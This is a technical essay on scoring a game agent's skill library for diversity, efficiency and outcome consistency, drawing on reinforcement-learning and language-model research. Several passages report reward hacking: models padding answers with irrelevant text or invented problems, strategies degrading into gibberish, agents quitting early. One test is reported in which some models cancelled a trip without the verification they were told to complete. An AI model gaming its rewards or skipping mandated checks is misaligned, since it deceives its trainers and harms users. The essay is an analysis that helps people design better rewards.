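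The policy and the discriminator improve together, since the policy moves towards states that reveal which skill it is using and the discriminator learns to identify the skill from those states. Eysenbach and colleagues also rewarded each skill for acting as randomly as possible, which forces skills to stay far apart to remain recognisable. Without any task reward, a simulated running animal learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over.

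DIAYN samples skills from a fixed, uniform distribution $p(z)$, so each gets an equal share of practice. This prevents a failure that could also affect skill libraries. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned which skills to practise and favoured those that were already easy to recognise. The others got no practice and never improved, leaving the system with a handful of skills. DIAYN's approach, however, requires a fixed number of skills from the start, which a library that grows one skill at a time doesn't have.

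### Curiosity, discriminability and variety among answers

Curiosity usually means rewarding an agent for error in its prediction of the next state, whereas diversity compares a skill with the others in the library. An attack with a random result can surprise the agent even on the hundredth use of its oldest skill. A granary skill can be new to the library even though the agent can already predict its results from the monument skill.

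DIAYN measures discriminability, which is how confidently an observer can tell which skill the agent is following. Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024), in *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL*, describe as a postulate in the field the idea that skills that are easier to tell apart also behave more differently. The postulate can fail because a small difference is enough to tell skills apart. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge this problem and added the reward for randomness to address it.

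Variety within a batch of a model's answers does not depend on what the model produced earlier. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared encouraging this variety with encouraging novelty relative to past answers, while training language models on maths problems. One version gave a count bonus for answers that the model had rarely produced over the whole of training, which is close to what a library's diversity term does. The other penalised repeated answers within the current batch. A model can fully achieve one aim and fail at the other, for example by filling a batch with eight copies of the rarest answer or by giving the same eight different answers every time.

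The results were less extreme, but the batch penalty still produced the most variety on problems the model had not yet solved. The model gave an average of 5.4 different answers per batch of eight with the batch penalty, 4.9 with the count bonus and 4.8 with neither. It solved more problems during training with the count bonus. A skill library that records everything the agent has learned needs the historical measure, while a list of five candidate skills for the current screen may benefit more from the batch measure.

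### How language-model agents decide that a skill is new

Few language-model agents compute any of these scores. Most simply decide whether a skill is a duplicate, though they do so at different points. Voyager seeks novelty before it creates a skill, by asking GPT-4 for a task unlike those the agent has done. The Bottom-Up Agent stores skills first and later has GPT-4o merge those that do the same thing.

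*SkillFoundry* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) turns scientific software, papers and databases into skills for coding agents, and checks each candidate skill against those other people have published. It searches public collections such as SkillHub and SkillSMP using keywords from the candidate's task description. If the search finds no skill that completes the same task, the candidate counts as novel. SkillFoundry discards a candidate that has the same task description and method as an existing skill, and merges a candidate with an existing skill that complements it. Of 286 skills, 71.1% counted as novel.

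That figure depends on how well the search works. If a published skill does the same job but uses different terminology, the keywords won't match it and SkillFoundry will count the candidate as new, as with the renamed monument skill, except that here the renaming is accidental. The test also doesn't measure whether a skill is useful. SkillFoundry runs each skill to check that it executes, and Shen and colleagues separately gave the whole library to a coding agent, whose average accuracy on a set of scientific tasks rose from 61.2% to 66.7%. That experiment compared all the skills with none, so it can't show whether the novel ones helped more than the others.

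One advantage of a yes-or-no decision over a graded score is that it creates less pressure towards eccentric skills, because a skill that has passed gains nothing by being even more unusual.

### Renamed skills, duplicate routes and endless variants

Rewording is the easiest way to game a score based on text. In *UpSkill*, Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this when they trained language models with a reward from the same family as DIAYN's. They put a strategy number from 1 to 5 at the start of each maths question and rewarded the model when its choice of words depended strongly on the number. They hoped for five ways of solving the problem, but the strategies tended to differ in formatting or paraphrase. They then tried to get closer to meaning by measuring the differences between embeddings of the answers, but the results were either statistically insignificant or worse. An embedding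 is still computed from text, so it can only partly separate an answer's meaning from its wording.

Measuring effects deals with rewording, but we still have to decide when two effects are the same. Song and colleagues had an unusually good solution. They counted only final answers and used a program that recognises when two mathematical expressions are equal, so "0.5" and "1/2" share one count. The reasoning can be written out in many ways, but the models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, which is few enough to count.

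Even then, a model could learn to earn the bonus by putting a rare answer at the end of unchanged reasoning. To prevent this "bonus hacking", Song and colleagues left the final answer out of the training update, so that the bonus could change only the reasoning before it.

Games have no equivalent of that equality checker, so an engineer has to choose a similarity threshold. Setting it too high or too low is risky, as SAG-Agent's 672-state and 4-state maps showed. Merging similar screens also hides differences that matter later. Two screens may look the same even if only one player has the gold to buy a granary.

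Trivial variants are harder to deal with because their effects do differ. In a game that lets players rename their cities, an agent can call its capital A, then B, then AA, and each name is a state that no stored skill produces. Novelty search has the same weakness. In a test with two of the maze's outer walls removed, robots could wander into the empty space outside, where every new stopping point counted as novel. The success rate fell from 39 runs in 40 to 5 in 100. Selecting for closeness to the goal succeeded in only 2 runs in 100 on this open map, so the result doesn't favour objectives over novelty. It does show that novelty search worked in the closed maze partly because the walls left few useless things to do.

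*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) caps its diversity reward so that a language model can't keep increasing its reward by becoming more unusual. But the cap applies to each output separately, so an agent that renames its city a thousand times can collect the capped reward each time.

A stronger fix is to count only certain effects, such as changes in buildings, units, territory and technologies, so that city names earn no reward. But someone who knows the game has to write the list of effects, and the agent gets no credit for discovering anything the list omits. If the agent is meant to learn an unfamiliar environment from scratch, there may be nobody who can write the list.

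### The noisy television

A source of random images gives the agent endless variants that it doesn't have to invent. If a television shows a random picture whenever the agent presses a button, each picture is far from all the stored ones, so a distance score stays high. Each picture also has a count of 1, so the count bonus never falls. Prediction error stays high too, because the next picture is unpredictable.

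*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this thought experiment. Its agents explored a three-dimensional maze and earned an intrinsic reward for prediction error, along with a reward from the maze. When the experimenters added a television that changed channels at random in response to an action, learning slowed drastically. With enough training, the agents sometimes still learned to collect the maze's reward reliably.

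The same paper points out that an agent with a poor model, or one that sees only part of the situation, faces this problem even when the environment isn't truly random. An agent playing a strategy game through screenshots usually sees only part of the situation, because rival nations move out of sight. A skill that starts a new game would be an almost perfect example of the problem, because it produces a new map every time.

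One remedy is to ignore whatever the agent can't affect. Inverse dynamics features do this by training a network to predict, from two successive states, which action the agent took between them. The network doesn't need information about passing clouds or flickering lights to make that prediction. RIDE, the reward for change described earlier, relies on the same idea. The remedy fails when the agent holds the remote control to a noisy TV, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains, because the agent's action changes the picture even though the agent can't choose what the picture will be. Since a skill is a sequence of actions, almost every source of randomness it could exploit is likewise something the agent can trigger but not control.

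Another remedy is to reward learning progress, which is the fall in prediction error over time:

$$LP = \bar{e}(\text{earlier}) - \bar{e}(\text{now})$$

where $\bar{e}$ is an average error over a short window. If an agent's error at predicting a menu falls from 0.8 to 0.3, it earns 0.5. If its error at predicting the television stays at 0.8, it earns nothing. Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger applied this to skills by having their agent practise whichever skill most improved the discriminator's guesses across the whole set. It learned distinguishable skills sooner than DIAYN did, and it kept practising a broad set of them. The evidence comes from small simulations and plots of how well the skills separate, and the authors present it as a proof of concept.

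Scoring skills by learning progress creates a bias against those that take a long time to start improving. In one run, the agent largely ignored one skill until it became easier to learn or the others yielded less progress. Measuring learning progress also requires repeated attempts at each skill, whereas the Bottom-Up Agent stores a skill after its first success.

*Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes a third approach, which rewards unusual surprises. A memory network tries to reconstruct each surprise, and the agent earns a reward only for the part the network fails to reconstruct, so constant static soon stops earning a reward. In a maze with a noisy television, the agent watched the television less than the comparison agent did and scored 0.9 against 0.85. The gain is small, but this was the only intrinsic reward in the test that beat an agent without one.

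DIAYN is partly protected against the distraction of a television showing random pictures. The pictures carry no information about which skill the agent is using, so the discriminator can't tell apart two skills that both watch the television. But one skill can still earn reward by being the only one that stays in front of the television, since that state is easy to recognise.

### Skills that differ but barely move

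DIAYN's weakness is that its reward stops rising once the discriminator can identify every skill. Suppose four skills move a scout north, south, east and west. A perfect discriminator gives each a reward of $\ln 4$, or 1.39, whether they move it one pixel or fifty map tiles. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) makes this objection to all methods that maximise mutual information, meaning the amount that an agent's state reveals about its skill. These methods often learn skills that are easy to tell apart but barely move the agent, which later papers call static skills.

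In a maze experiment in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), DIAYN's skills followed clearly separate paths after 250,000 steps, but none had reached the right-hand side.

The 2022 paper's method, called LSD, rewards distance as well as difference. It gives each skill a direction $z$ and learns a function $\phi$ that turns states into points. The reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

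$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^{\top} z$$

subject to the condition that $\phi$ never places two states further apart than they really are. This condition is the Lipschitz constraint in the title. Without it, the network could earn a large reward by magnifying a one-pixel movement. With it, a skill whose direction has length 1 can earn at most 50 for moving the scout 50 tiles in a straight line, and at most 0.01 for moving it a hundredth of a tile.

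LSD measures how far apart two states are by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between lists of numbers. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) criticises this measure for treating every number alike. If a game state consists of the player's gold and number of cities, earning 100 gold counts as a change 100 times as large as founding a city.

The problem is worse with images, where opening a full-screen menu changes most of the pixels and finishing a monument may change a few dozen. *METRA* (2023) therefore measures temporal distance, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. $\phi$ can place neighbouring states at most 1 apart, so opening the menu earns at most 1, while a monument that takes 12 turns to build can earn more. The measure doesn't depend on how the screen represents the game. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) reports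 that distance-based methods have recently had the best results in environments where the agent sees only pixels.

Temporal distance has its own loophole in a strategy game, because an agent can reach a distant state just by ending its turn repeatedly. The state after 50 empty turns is at least 50 steps from the start, though reaching it isn't difficult. The method also needs a lot of experience to learn distances. In Xiao and colleagues' maze, which is far simpler than Civilization V, each agent took 250,000 steps, while the Bottom-Up Agent was limited to 1,000 steps per game.

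Xiao and colleagues reward each skill for visiting states where other skills rarely go. They note that this reward alone can make each skill collapse onto a single state of its own. To prevent this, they weaken the incentive to avoid states that other skills visit and add a count-like bonus for states that the skill itself has seldom visited. The skills then spread out, overlap, separate and spread out again. The method needs a model that estimates how often every skill visits every state, which is practical for a fixed set of skills but harder for a library that keeps growing.

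Distance can also reward unwanted side effects. A skill that orders a monument and sells the city's granary changes the game state more than one that only orders the monument. *Focused Skill Discovery* addresses this by training skills to control particular variables without changing others. Like the list of effects that count, this requires the state to be described as separate variables, which an agent that works from screenshots would have to construct first.

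### How language models game diversity rewards

Language models trained directly for diversity provide the clearest evidence of gaming, because researchers can read what the models learned to write. Chen and colleagues replaced average distance with a determinant to avoid the two-city problem. The determinant measures how widely a group of answers spreads out in embedding space. For two answers whose embeddings have similarity $c$, it equals $1 - c^2$, so unrelated answers score 1 and answers with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.19. Any group that contains an exact duplicate scores 0.

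They added this score to a reward for correct final answers on grade-school maths problems. The model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text. In one example, it correctly counted a girl's coins and then started on an unrelated question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5. The correct answer earned the task reward, and the extra text made the model's answers differ.

Chen and colleagues tried multiplying the diversity score by the answer's similarity to the question, so that irrelevant text would earn less, but the model adapted. After working out how long a man named Bobby spent on breaks, it invented a second problem about walking Bobby's dog. The gaming disappeared only when they replaced the check on the final answer with a reward model, a network that rates the quality of the entire response. Similar gaming could occur with a skill library. An agent could order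 a monument and then add three pointless clicks, which would make its action sequence unlike any in the library but leave the result unchanged.

Even with a reward model, the balance between diversity and quality was easily upset. When Chen and colleagues reduced a stabilising constant in the diversity score to a tenth of its usual value, the share of distinct words across a set of answers rose from 0.28 to 0.57, but the average quality rating fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

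*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives a longer list of ways to game the score, including irrelevant, malformed and needlessly long answers. It rewards each answer for its distance from the nearest other answer in the group, but only if the answer meets a quality threshold. It also separately penalizes excessive length, switching to another language and faulty formatting. These penalties work against known tricks, but someone has to notice a new trick before adding a penalty for it.

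Several other systems reward novelty only when the answer is correct. *ExTra* (2026) stores embeddings of a model's earlier answers to each question, much like a skill library, and rewards a new answer for differing from them if it is right. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) rewards correct answers whose reasoning is improbable under a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. Freezing the copy keeps the standard of novelty from shifting as the model learns, but a trick can then keep earning rewards long after the model has come to use it routinely.

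Song and colleagues gave their count bonus for wrong answers too. The models solved more problems during training but didn't consistently do better on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus kept leading the models back to answers that had already proved wrong, since the second appearance of an answer still gets 0.71. When they subtracted a constant of 0.5 from the bonus, the models' test results improved consistently. With that constant, an answer gets a positive signal for its first three appearances, nothing for its fourth and a penalty after that.

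The correctness requirement is the most effective of these repairs, but an agent without a task reward can't use it. *UpSkill* offers some evidence on what happens without it. In some of Shah and colleagues' training runs, the strategies turned into different kinds of gibberish, which are very easy to tell apart. Two runs with Meta's Llama model that differed only in learning rate ended with diversity rewards of 6.33 and 6.35, but the first was solving 67% of its training problems and the second 1%. These runs also had a reward for correct answers, which didn't prevent the second from failing.

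Yet the diversity reward helped when training stayed stable. Shah and colleagues measured how often at least one of five attempts was correct. Training Alibaba's Qwen model on the diversity reward alone, without correct answers, raised this rate by 5.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for training on correctness alone. The gain probably depends on what the model could already do, since Qwen started at 86% and the reward only had to spread its attempts over methods it knew. It also depended on stopping before the strategies degenerated, and an agent with no correct answers to check has no obvious way to know when to stop.

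## Efficiency: scoring a skill by its number of actions

The efficiency term in *Rethinking Agent Design* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the Bottom-Up Agent, came without a formula. The simplest one charges a fixed price for each action in a skill:

$$R_{\text{efficiency}}(\sigma) = -c\,k$$

Here $k$ is the number of actions in the skill $\sigma$, and $c$ is the penalty for each action. With $c = 0.1$, the two-click monument skill scores −0.2, and a seven-click version of it scores −0.7.

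### What an engineer can count

An engineer could instead count the actions an agent needs to finish a whole task. This judges a skill by how much work it saves, but it requires a task. An engineer could also count tokens or money, which would include the model's reading and reasoning, or count how often the model has to stop and choose what to do next.

Combining several actions into one skill can reduce the number of model calls but worsen the efficiency score. When the Bottom-Up Agent replays a seven-click recording, GPT-4o chooses the skill once and a program carries out the clicks. If the library stored each click as a separate skill, GPT-4o would have to read the screen and choose a skill seven times. The separate skills would cost several times as much to use for the same seven clicks, but the formula would give each of them a better score than the recording.

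For agents that store skills as written instructions, length usually means the length of the text. *SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether shorter text is better by writing each skill in two versions with the same knowledge, either as a single long file or as a short opening file that pointed to supporting files. Over 82 tasks, agents opened an average of 3.85 skill files per run with the short version and 1.18 with the long one, so some of the reading moved to the supporting files. Agents passed 17 more runs out of 410 with the short version (4.1 percentage points), a difference that chance could fairly easily produce if the runs were independent. The short version helped less on tasks that depended on exact thresholds or output formats.

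### The case for short skills

Supporters of an efficiency term can argue that short routines cost less, break less often and contain fewer wasted steps.

The efficiency argument for fewer actions is strong when a model decides every action. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, point out that the result of each tool call (such as a web search) stays in the model's input, so the model processes it again on every later turn. If an agent makes ten calls that each return 1,000 tokens and then answers, it reads 55,000 tokens of results. With five calls it reads 15,000. Halving the calls cuts this reading by almost three quarters, before any discount for repeated text. But when a recorded skill runs, the model doesn't read a result after each click, so an extra click adds a fraction of a second and almost no tokens.

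A shorter skill has fewer actions that can fail. If each click lands correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, a two-click skill works 96% of the time and a seven-click skill 87%. But some extra actions remove a risk. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) compared ways for an agent to edit code. An instruction to replace line 40 is shorter than one that quotes the text to replace. But when a file had shifted by a single line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files without raising an error, whereas edits that searched for quoted text failed cleanly. A recorded click at a fixed screen position has much the same weakness as a line number, so a skill that first locates the button is longer but safer.

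There is good evidence that agents waste steps. Ye and colleagues had a judge label 221 attempts by Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a test of long research tasks. In 82.8% of attempts, the agent made at least one call that it could have skipped or merged with a neighbouring call, and 68.0% of all calls were removable. The rate was similar for a 9-billion-parameter model and a model three times larger.

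The number of calls is a poor measure of how much harm waste does. The most common kind of waste, a call that returned nothing new, was also the least harmful. Wrong answers occurred more often alongside repeated calls and clues that the agent saw but never followed up.

Agents also make too few calls. *MANTRA* (2026) tests whether agents follow written procedures when they use tools. Across six models, 76% of failed checks involved a missing call, because agents tended to change a record without first looking up what the manual required. Counting calls alone doesn't distinguish a wasted search from a necessary one. Based on its cost measurements, *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) similarly rejects a fixed global rule, because the right amount of effort depends on the model, the task and the program that runs the model.

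### One call in place of six actions

The main objection to a per-skill length penalty is that a library is useful because one call can replace many actions. Suppose the agent sets up each new city with the same six clicks, and it does this for 20 cities. Without a library it has to choose 120 actions. If it stores the routine, it needs 6 actions to define it and 20 calls to use it, or 26 in total. It could also store each of the six clicks as a skill of its own:

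| | Six one-click skills | One six-click skill |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks the game receives | 120 | 120 |
| Choices the model makes | 120 | 20 |
| Actions to define the skills, plus calls | 126 | 26 |
| Average efficiency score at 0.1 per action | −0.1 | −0.6 |

The library that saves no effort gets the better efficiency score. A skill of $k$ actions that serves $n$ tasks saves effort when $nk > n + k$, or equivalently $(n-1)(k-1) > 1$. The six-click routine saves effort from its second use and a two-click skill from its third, but a one-click skill never does, however often the agent uses it.

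Even a single recorded click spares the agent from having to aim again, a benefit that this calculation leaves out. Still, an agent could raise its average efficiency score by splitting every long skill into single clicks, without gaining any new abilities.

A length penalty is easier to justify when it compares skills with the same effect. If one skill orders a monument in two clicks and another takes seven, the agent should probably keep the shorter one. But this requires a test for whether two effects are the same, which raises the same difficulties as the diversity term.

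### Scoring the library and the tasks together

Another approach is to score the library and the tasks it serves as a single total. This is the principle of minimum description length, which *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) states as

$$\text{MDL} = L(\text{library}) + \sum_i L(\text{program}_i \mid \text{library})$$

Here $L$ is the length of a description, and $\text{program}_i$ is the solution to task $i$, written using the library. The best library makes the total as small as possible. A long skill raises the first part once and lowers the second each time a solution uses it, so the total includes the comparison of 120 with 26 from the city example.

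*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) is built on this principle. It starts with a few basic functions and a set of programming tasks, each defined by examples. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, then looks for fragments that the solutions share and adds a fragment to its library if doing so shortens the total description. It also trains a neural network to guess which library functions a new task will need. From 109 tasks on lists of numbers, it built about 20 reusable operations, which let it sort a list with 5 function calls. The same program takes 32 calls in the original functions, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute-force search would take more than $10^{72}$ years.

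A library shouldn't grow without limit, because each added skill enlarges the search for other programs. The difficulty of finding a program is roughly the number of options at each step raised to the power of the number of steps. With 10 basic actions, there are a million possible six-action sequences. Adding the city routine to the library lets the agent find it in one choice among 11, but a task that needs six unrelated actions now has $11^6$ sequences to search, or about 1.8 million. The neural network counteracts this by steering the search away from unlikely functions.

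*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) made the search for shared fragments thousands of times faster with a tool called Stitch. Stitch looks for the fragment that roughly maximizes its size times the number of places where it fits. A six-action routine that fits in 20 places scores 120, and a one-action fragment that fits in the same places scores 20. The per-skill penalty ranks the one-action fragment higher.

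The fragments can also contain blanks. In one example, three programs each add 3 to the product of a different pair of numbers, and Stitch extracts a single function with two blanks. The Bottom-Up Agent's fixed recordings have no blanks. *LILO* (2023) adds documentation to compression, so each extracted function has something like a descriptor.

These systems count a program only if it solves its task. An agent without a task reward could instead compress a log of its own past actions. If it had opened and closed a menu 200 times, "open and close the menu" would compress the log very well. This method finds frequent action sequences, but frequency is evidence of value only if the logged actions were worth taking.

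### Options that shrink to a single step

Research on options, the multi-step actions of reinforcement learning, encountered the problem of short skills well before research on language-model agents did. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) trained agents that learned their own options while playing Atari games. The reward was the game score, with no penalty for length. Even so, the probability that an option would end at any given step quickly rose to 100%, so every option lasted a single step.

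This happens because the game score doesn't reward an agent for continuing an option. An agent that makes a new choice at every step can, in principle, play as well as any agent that commits to a longer routine. Options save the effort of choosing, which the score doesn't measure.

Harb and colleagues therefore charged the agent a "deliberation cost", $\eta$, each time it switched options. For an option that continues at each step with probability $\kappa$, the average cost per step is

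$$(1 - \gamma\kappa)\,\eta$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that gives later costs slightly less weight. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, an option that always ends after one step costs $\eta$ per step. An option that continues with probability 0.9 costs about $0.11\eta$. This charge pushes the agent towards longer options, whereas the efficiency term pushes it towards shorter skills. Both claim to measure economy, but the efficiency term charges for actions and the deliberation cost charges for decisions.

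In the maze game Amidar, the charge had the intended effect on behaviour. The agent kept to one option along a corridor and switched at certain intersections, where it had a real decision to make. Harb and colleagues tried nine versions of the charge in each of four games:

| Game | Score with no charge | Lowest score with a charge | Highest score with a charge | Versions that beat no charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
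| Amidar | 512 | 285 | 880 | 6 of 9 |
| Asterix | 1,950 | 700 | 8,700 | 8 of 9 |
| Breakout | 395 | 182 | 430 | 5 of 9 |
| Hero | 2,625 | 0 | 20,100 | 8 of 9 |

The penalty seems to help a lot in Asterix and Hero, and little if at all in Breakout. Scores don't rise or fall steadily with the size of the penalty, so random variation in training probably explains much of the difference between them. The best of nine tries therefore overstates what a designer could expect from a single try.

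A skill library could use the same idea by penalizing the agent each time it chooses a skill. The risk is that skills become too long, the opposite of the problem with the one-click library. For example, a 20-click recording would keep clicking even after a rival's declaration of war had opened a new window over the buttons.

### Doing nothing and stopping early

Under the formula $-ck$, the best skill has no actions, because it scores 0 and every other skill scores less. The Bottom-Up Agent's rule that a new skill must visibly change the screen would exclude this empty skill. Any single click that changes the screen would then score highest, and the agent tries single clicks first, so it would already have found plenty of them.

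A penalty on every step also gives an agent a reason to end its task early. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each tool call subtracts 0.1. An agent that makes 12 calls and answers correctly scores −0.2, while an agent that makes no calls and guesses wrongly scores 0. The incentive to give up grows with the number of calls a task needs. In a strategy game with no task reward, nothing offsets the penalty, so a one-click skill that quits to the main menu ends the game with the smallest penalty.

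Agents sometimes stop early even without a penalty for each step. In MANTRA's customer-service tasks, the most common forbidden action was transferring the customer to a human when the policy told the agent to handle the request itself. An efficiency term would reinforce this behavior.

### Rewarding economy only after success

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, tried to save tool calls without rewarding failure. They trained language models to answer questions with the help of a search engine or a code interpreter. Their method, optimal tool call-controlled policy optimization (OTC), multiplies two rewards:

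$$r = r_{\text{correct}} \times r_{\text{tool}}, \qquad r_{\text{tool}} = \cos\!\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m + c}\right)$$

$r_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $m$ is the number of calls, and $c$ is a constant that Wang, Qian and colleagues set to the maximum number of calls. With a maximum of four, a right answer scores 1 with no calls, 0.87 with one and 0.5 with four. A wrong answer scores 0, however few calls the model made. When they added the rewards for correctness and efficiency instead of multiplying them, the model learned to score higher by making fewer calls without getting the answer right.

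They compared OTC with Search-R1, a method that rewards only correct answers:

| Model size and question set | Search-R1: correct answers | Search-R1: calls | OTC: correct answers | OTC: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, Natural Questions | 44.9% | 3.28 | 44.6% | 1.04 |
| 7 billion, HotpotQA | 38.0% | 3.74 | 38.3% | 1.46 |
| 3 billion, Natural Questions | 40.3% | 1.74 | 35.5% | 1.01 |
| 3 billion, HotpotQA | 27.9% | 1.72 | 26.0% | 1.03 |

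The larger model kept its accuracy with less than half the calls, and on five other question sets it did slightly better than Search-R1. The smaller model lost nearly 5 points on Natural Questions. In a second version of OTC, built on a different training algorithm, the smaller model gained 4 points on the same questions, so the penalty itself may not have caused the loss.

That second version compares $m$ with $n$, the smallest number of calls that has produced a right answer to the same question. The reward is highest when the two are equal. The weakness is that $n$ depends on the model's own attempts. If a single attempt gets the answer right with no calls, perhaps by luck, $n$ becomes 0, and from then on every call lowers the reward for that question.

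Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with this version to compare it with their own method. The 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter models were stable, but after 300 training steps the 27-billion-parameter model had almost stopped using tools, with 0.01 calls per attempt. This happened even though OTC doesn't reward using fewer calls when the answer is wrong. Ye and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training algorithm, which scores each attempt against a group of attempts at the same question. When no attempt in the group makes a call, the penalty for calls doesn't affect their relative scores, so training can't push the model back toward using tools.

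Their method, CARE-PO, sets a budget for each task before training. A judge reduces a known successful attempt to its essential steps, and the number of steps becomes the budget. The cost of an attempt is then

$$u = \frac{\text{calls} + \text{repeated calls}}{\text{budget}} + (1 - \text{share of the needed evidence found})$$

A repeated call counts twice, and an agent that skips its research is penalized for the evidence it didn't find. The reward for a successful attempt lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and falls as $u$ rises. A failed attempt always earns less than 0.5, so it can't outscore a success, however few actions it takes. Ye and colleagues also put the known successful attempt into each comparison group, so that at least one member always makes calls.

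On 165 GAIA questions, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model answered 40.2% correctly with 8.26 calls per question. After training, it answered 39.8% correctly with 3.42 calls in one setting and 43.8% with 4.44 in the other. The 27-billion-parameter model's lower-call setting raised its success rate from 51.3% to 57.4% while halving its calls. More than half of the 9-billion-parameter model's reduction in calls came from attempts that had previously hit the 20-call limit. Almost all of those attempts had ended in wrong answers, so much of the gain came from avoiding loops.

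Some of the reduction in calls was still harmful. The judge classed 21% of the removed calls as necessary. On four sets of shorter questions, where there was less waste to remove, the 9-billion model did worse than before training in both settings.

*AdaTIR* (2026) also adjusts its penalty to the difficulty of the task. When it limited every method to one call per question, OTC lost accuracy, by 14.2% in one case. AdaTIR's own model made 44.4% fewer calls than one trained without a penalty and gained 6.6 points on AIME 24. AIME 24 has only 30 competition maths problems, so the gain is two more correct answers.

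All three methods need a known correct answer, and CARE-PO also needs a successful attempt at every training task. For an agent without a task reward, a judge's verdict could replace $r_{\text{correct}}$, but the saving in actions would then be only as reliable as the judge.

### Rewarding a compact library

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOS*, rewarded a short library instead of short action sequences. They trained one model, the curator, to write, revise and delete skills stored as text files, while a second model with fixed weights used those skills on a series of related tasks. The curator's reward was

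$$r = r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{valid}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{quality}} + 0.05\,r_{\text{compression}}$$

$r_{\text{task}}$ is the success rate on the later tasks in the series, $r_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of the curator's edits that ran correctly, and $r_{\text{quality}}$ is a judge's rating of the skills. The compression reward is the average over the series of

$$1 - \frac{\text{tokens in the library}}{\text{tokens in the curator's input}}$$

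The compression reward was meant to stop the curator copying whole task records into the library. It doesn't depend on task success, so an empty library would earn the full reward of 1. Because the reward has a small weight, emptying the library can add at most 0.05 to the total, which is less than one extra success adds if the series has fewer than 20 later tasks.

The evidence that this reward helped is weak. On ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text, the full system succeeded on 61.2% of 140 test tasks in an average of 18.9 steps. Without the compression reward, it succeeded on 60.0% in 19.3 steps. The full system's success rate had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across three runs, so the 1.2-point gap could easily be chance. Success was 58.6% without the judge's quality rating and 57.3% with training on unrelated tasks. Those gaps are also smaller than the standard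 deviation, although all three altered versions succeeded less often and took more steps than the full system.

### Checks that leave no visible trace

The most worrying effect of an efficiency term is that it can remove steps that matter only when something goes wrong. Suppose one skill backs up a settings file before editing it, and another just edits it. The skill without the backup gets a higher efficiency score because it is shorter. If nothing goes wrong, the screen looks the same after either edit, so an agent that compares screenshots won't detect the missing backup.

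Models already skip verification steps, even without a length penalty. In one test in *AgentAbstain* (2026), the testers instructed the agent not to cancel a trip unless it had verified the traveller, then made the verification tool return an error. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped verification and cancelled. Claude Opus 4.7 read the customer's account record, treated that as verification, and also cancelled. Only OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 stopped because the check had failed. A score based on length would rank Sonnet above Opus, because Sonnet made the same cancellation in one fewer step.

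Checks can be very worthwhile. Althoubi tested a program that inspects each command before an agent runs it. Over 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Its two simplest tests, which check that the syntax is correct and that the named program exists, caught half of all errors with no false alarms.

Whether an efficiency term discourages a check depends on what the term counts. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) compared rules for when an agent may declare its work finished, using 576 runs with simulated tools. Compared with an ordinary controller, a rule that required evidence of completion added an average of 0.90 decision turns, 4,653 tokens and about a quarter of a cent per run, but only 0.045 tool calls. A penalty on tool calls would therefore barely discourage the rule's use, while a penalty on turns or tokens would discourage it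 much more. Yet at that price, the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one ten-dollar mistake in about 4,000 runs.

An engineer could exempt checks and backups from the penalty, but would first have to identify them. An agent learning an unfamiliar program from scratch can't easily tell a backup from a wasted click, because a backup has no visible effect until it is needed.

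## Outcome consistency: scoring a skill by whether its predicted effect occurs

A skill can be short and unlike anything else in the library and still not have the effect that its descriptor states. The consistency term should catch this failure. Computing it takes a descriptor, an observation of what happened, and a judge that decides whether the two match. In the simplest version,

$$R_{\text{consistency}} = J(d_\sigma, \mathcal{T})$$

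where $d_\sigma$ is the descriptor of the skill $\sigma$, $\mathcal{T}$ is the sequence of screens that follows the skill, and $J$ is the judge's verdict, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the monument skill starts a monument in nine runs out of ten, it averages 0.9.

A match doesn't prove that the skill caused the effect. Lintunen and colleagues point out that an agent can recognise its own influence only if it can separate the changes it caused from changes with other causes. For example, a skill with the descriptor "end the war" might only click on an empty patch of the map. If a rival happens to offer peace on that turn, the verdict is still 1, because the simple score doesn't account for what would have happened without the click.

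### Descriptors written before and after the run

A prediction made before acting can turn out false. A description written afterwards can hardly fail, because its writer has already seen the outcome.

In Du and colleagues' Bottom-Up Agent, GPT-4o writes each skill's descriptor after seeing the skill's effect. Comparing that descriptor with the same screens would test little more than GPT-4o's ability to describe a picture. If a random click happened to open the map, GPT-4o would write "open the map" and the click would get a full score, even if it never opened the map again.

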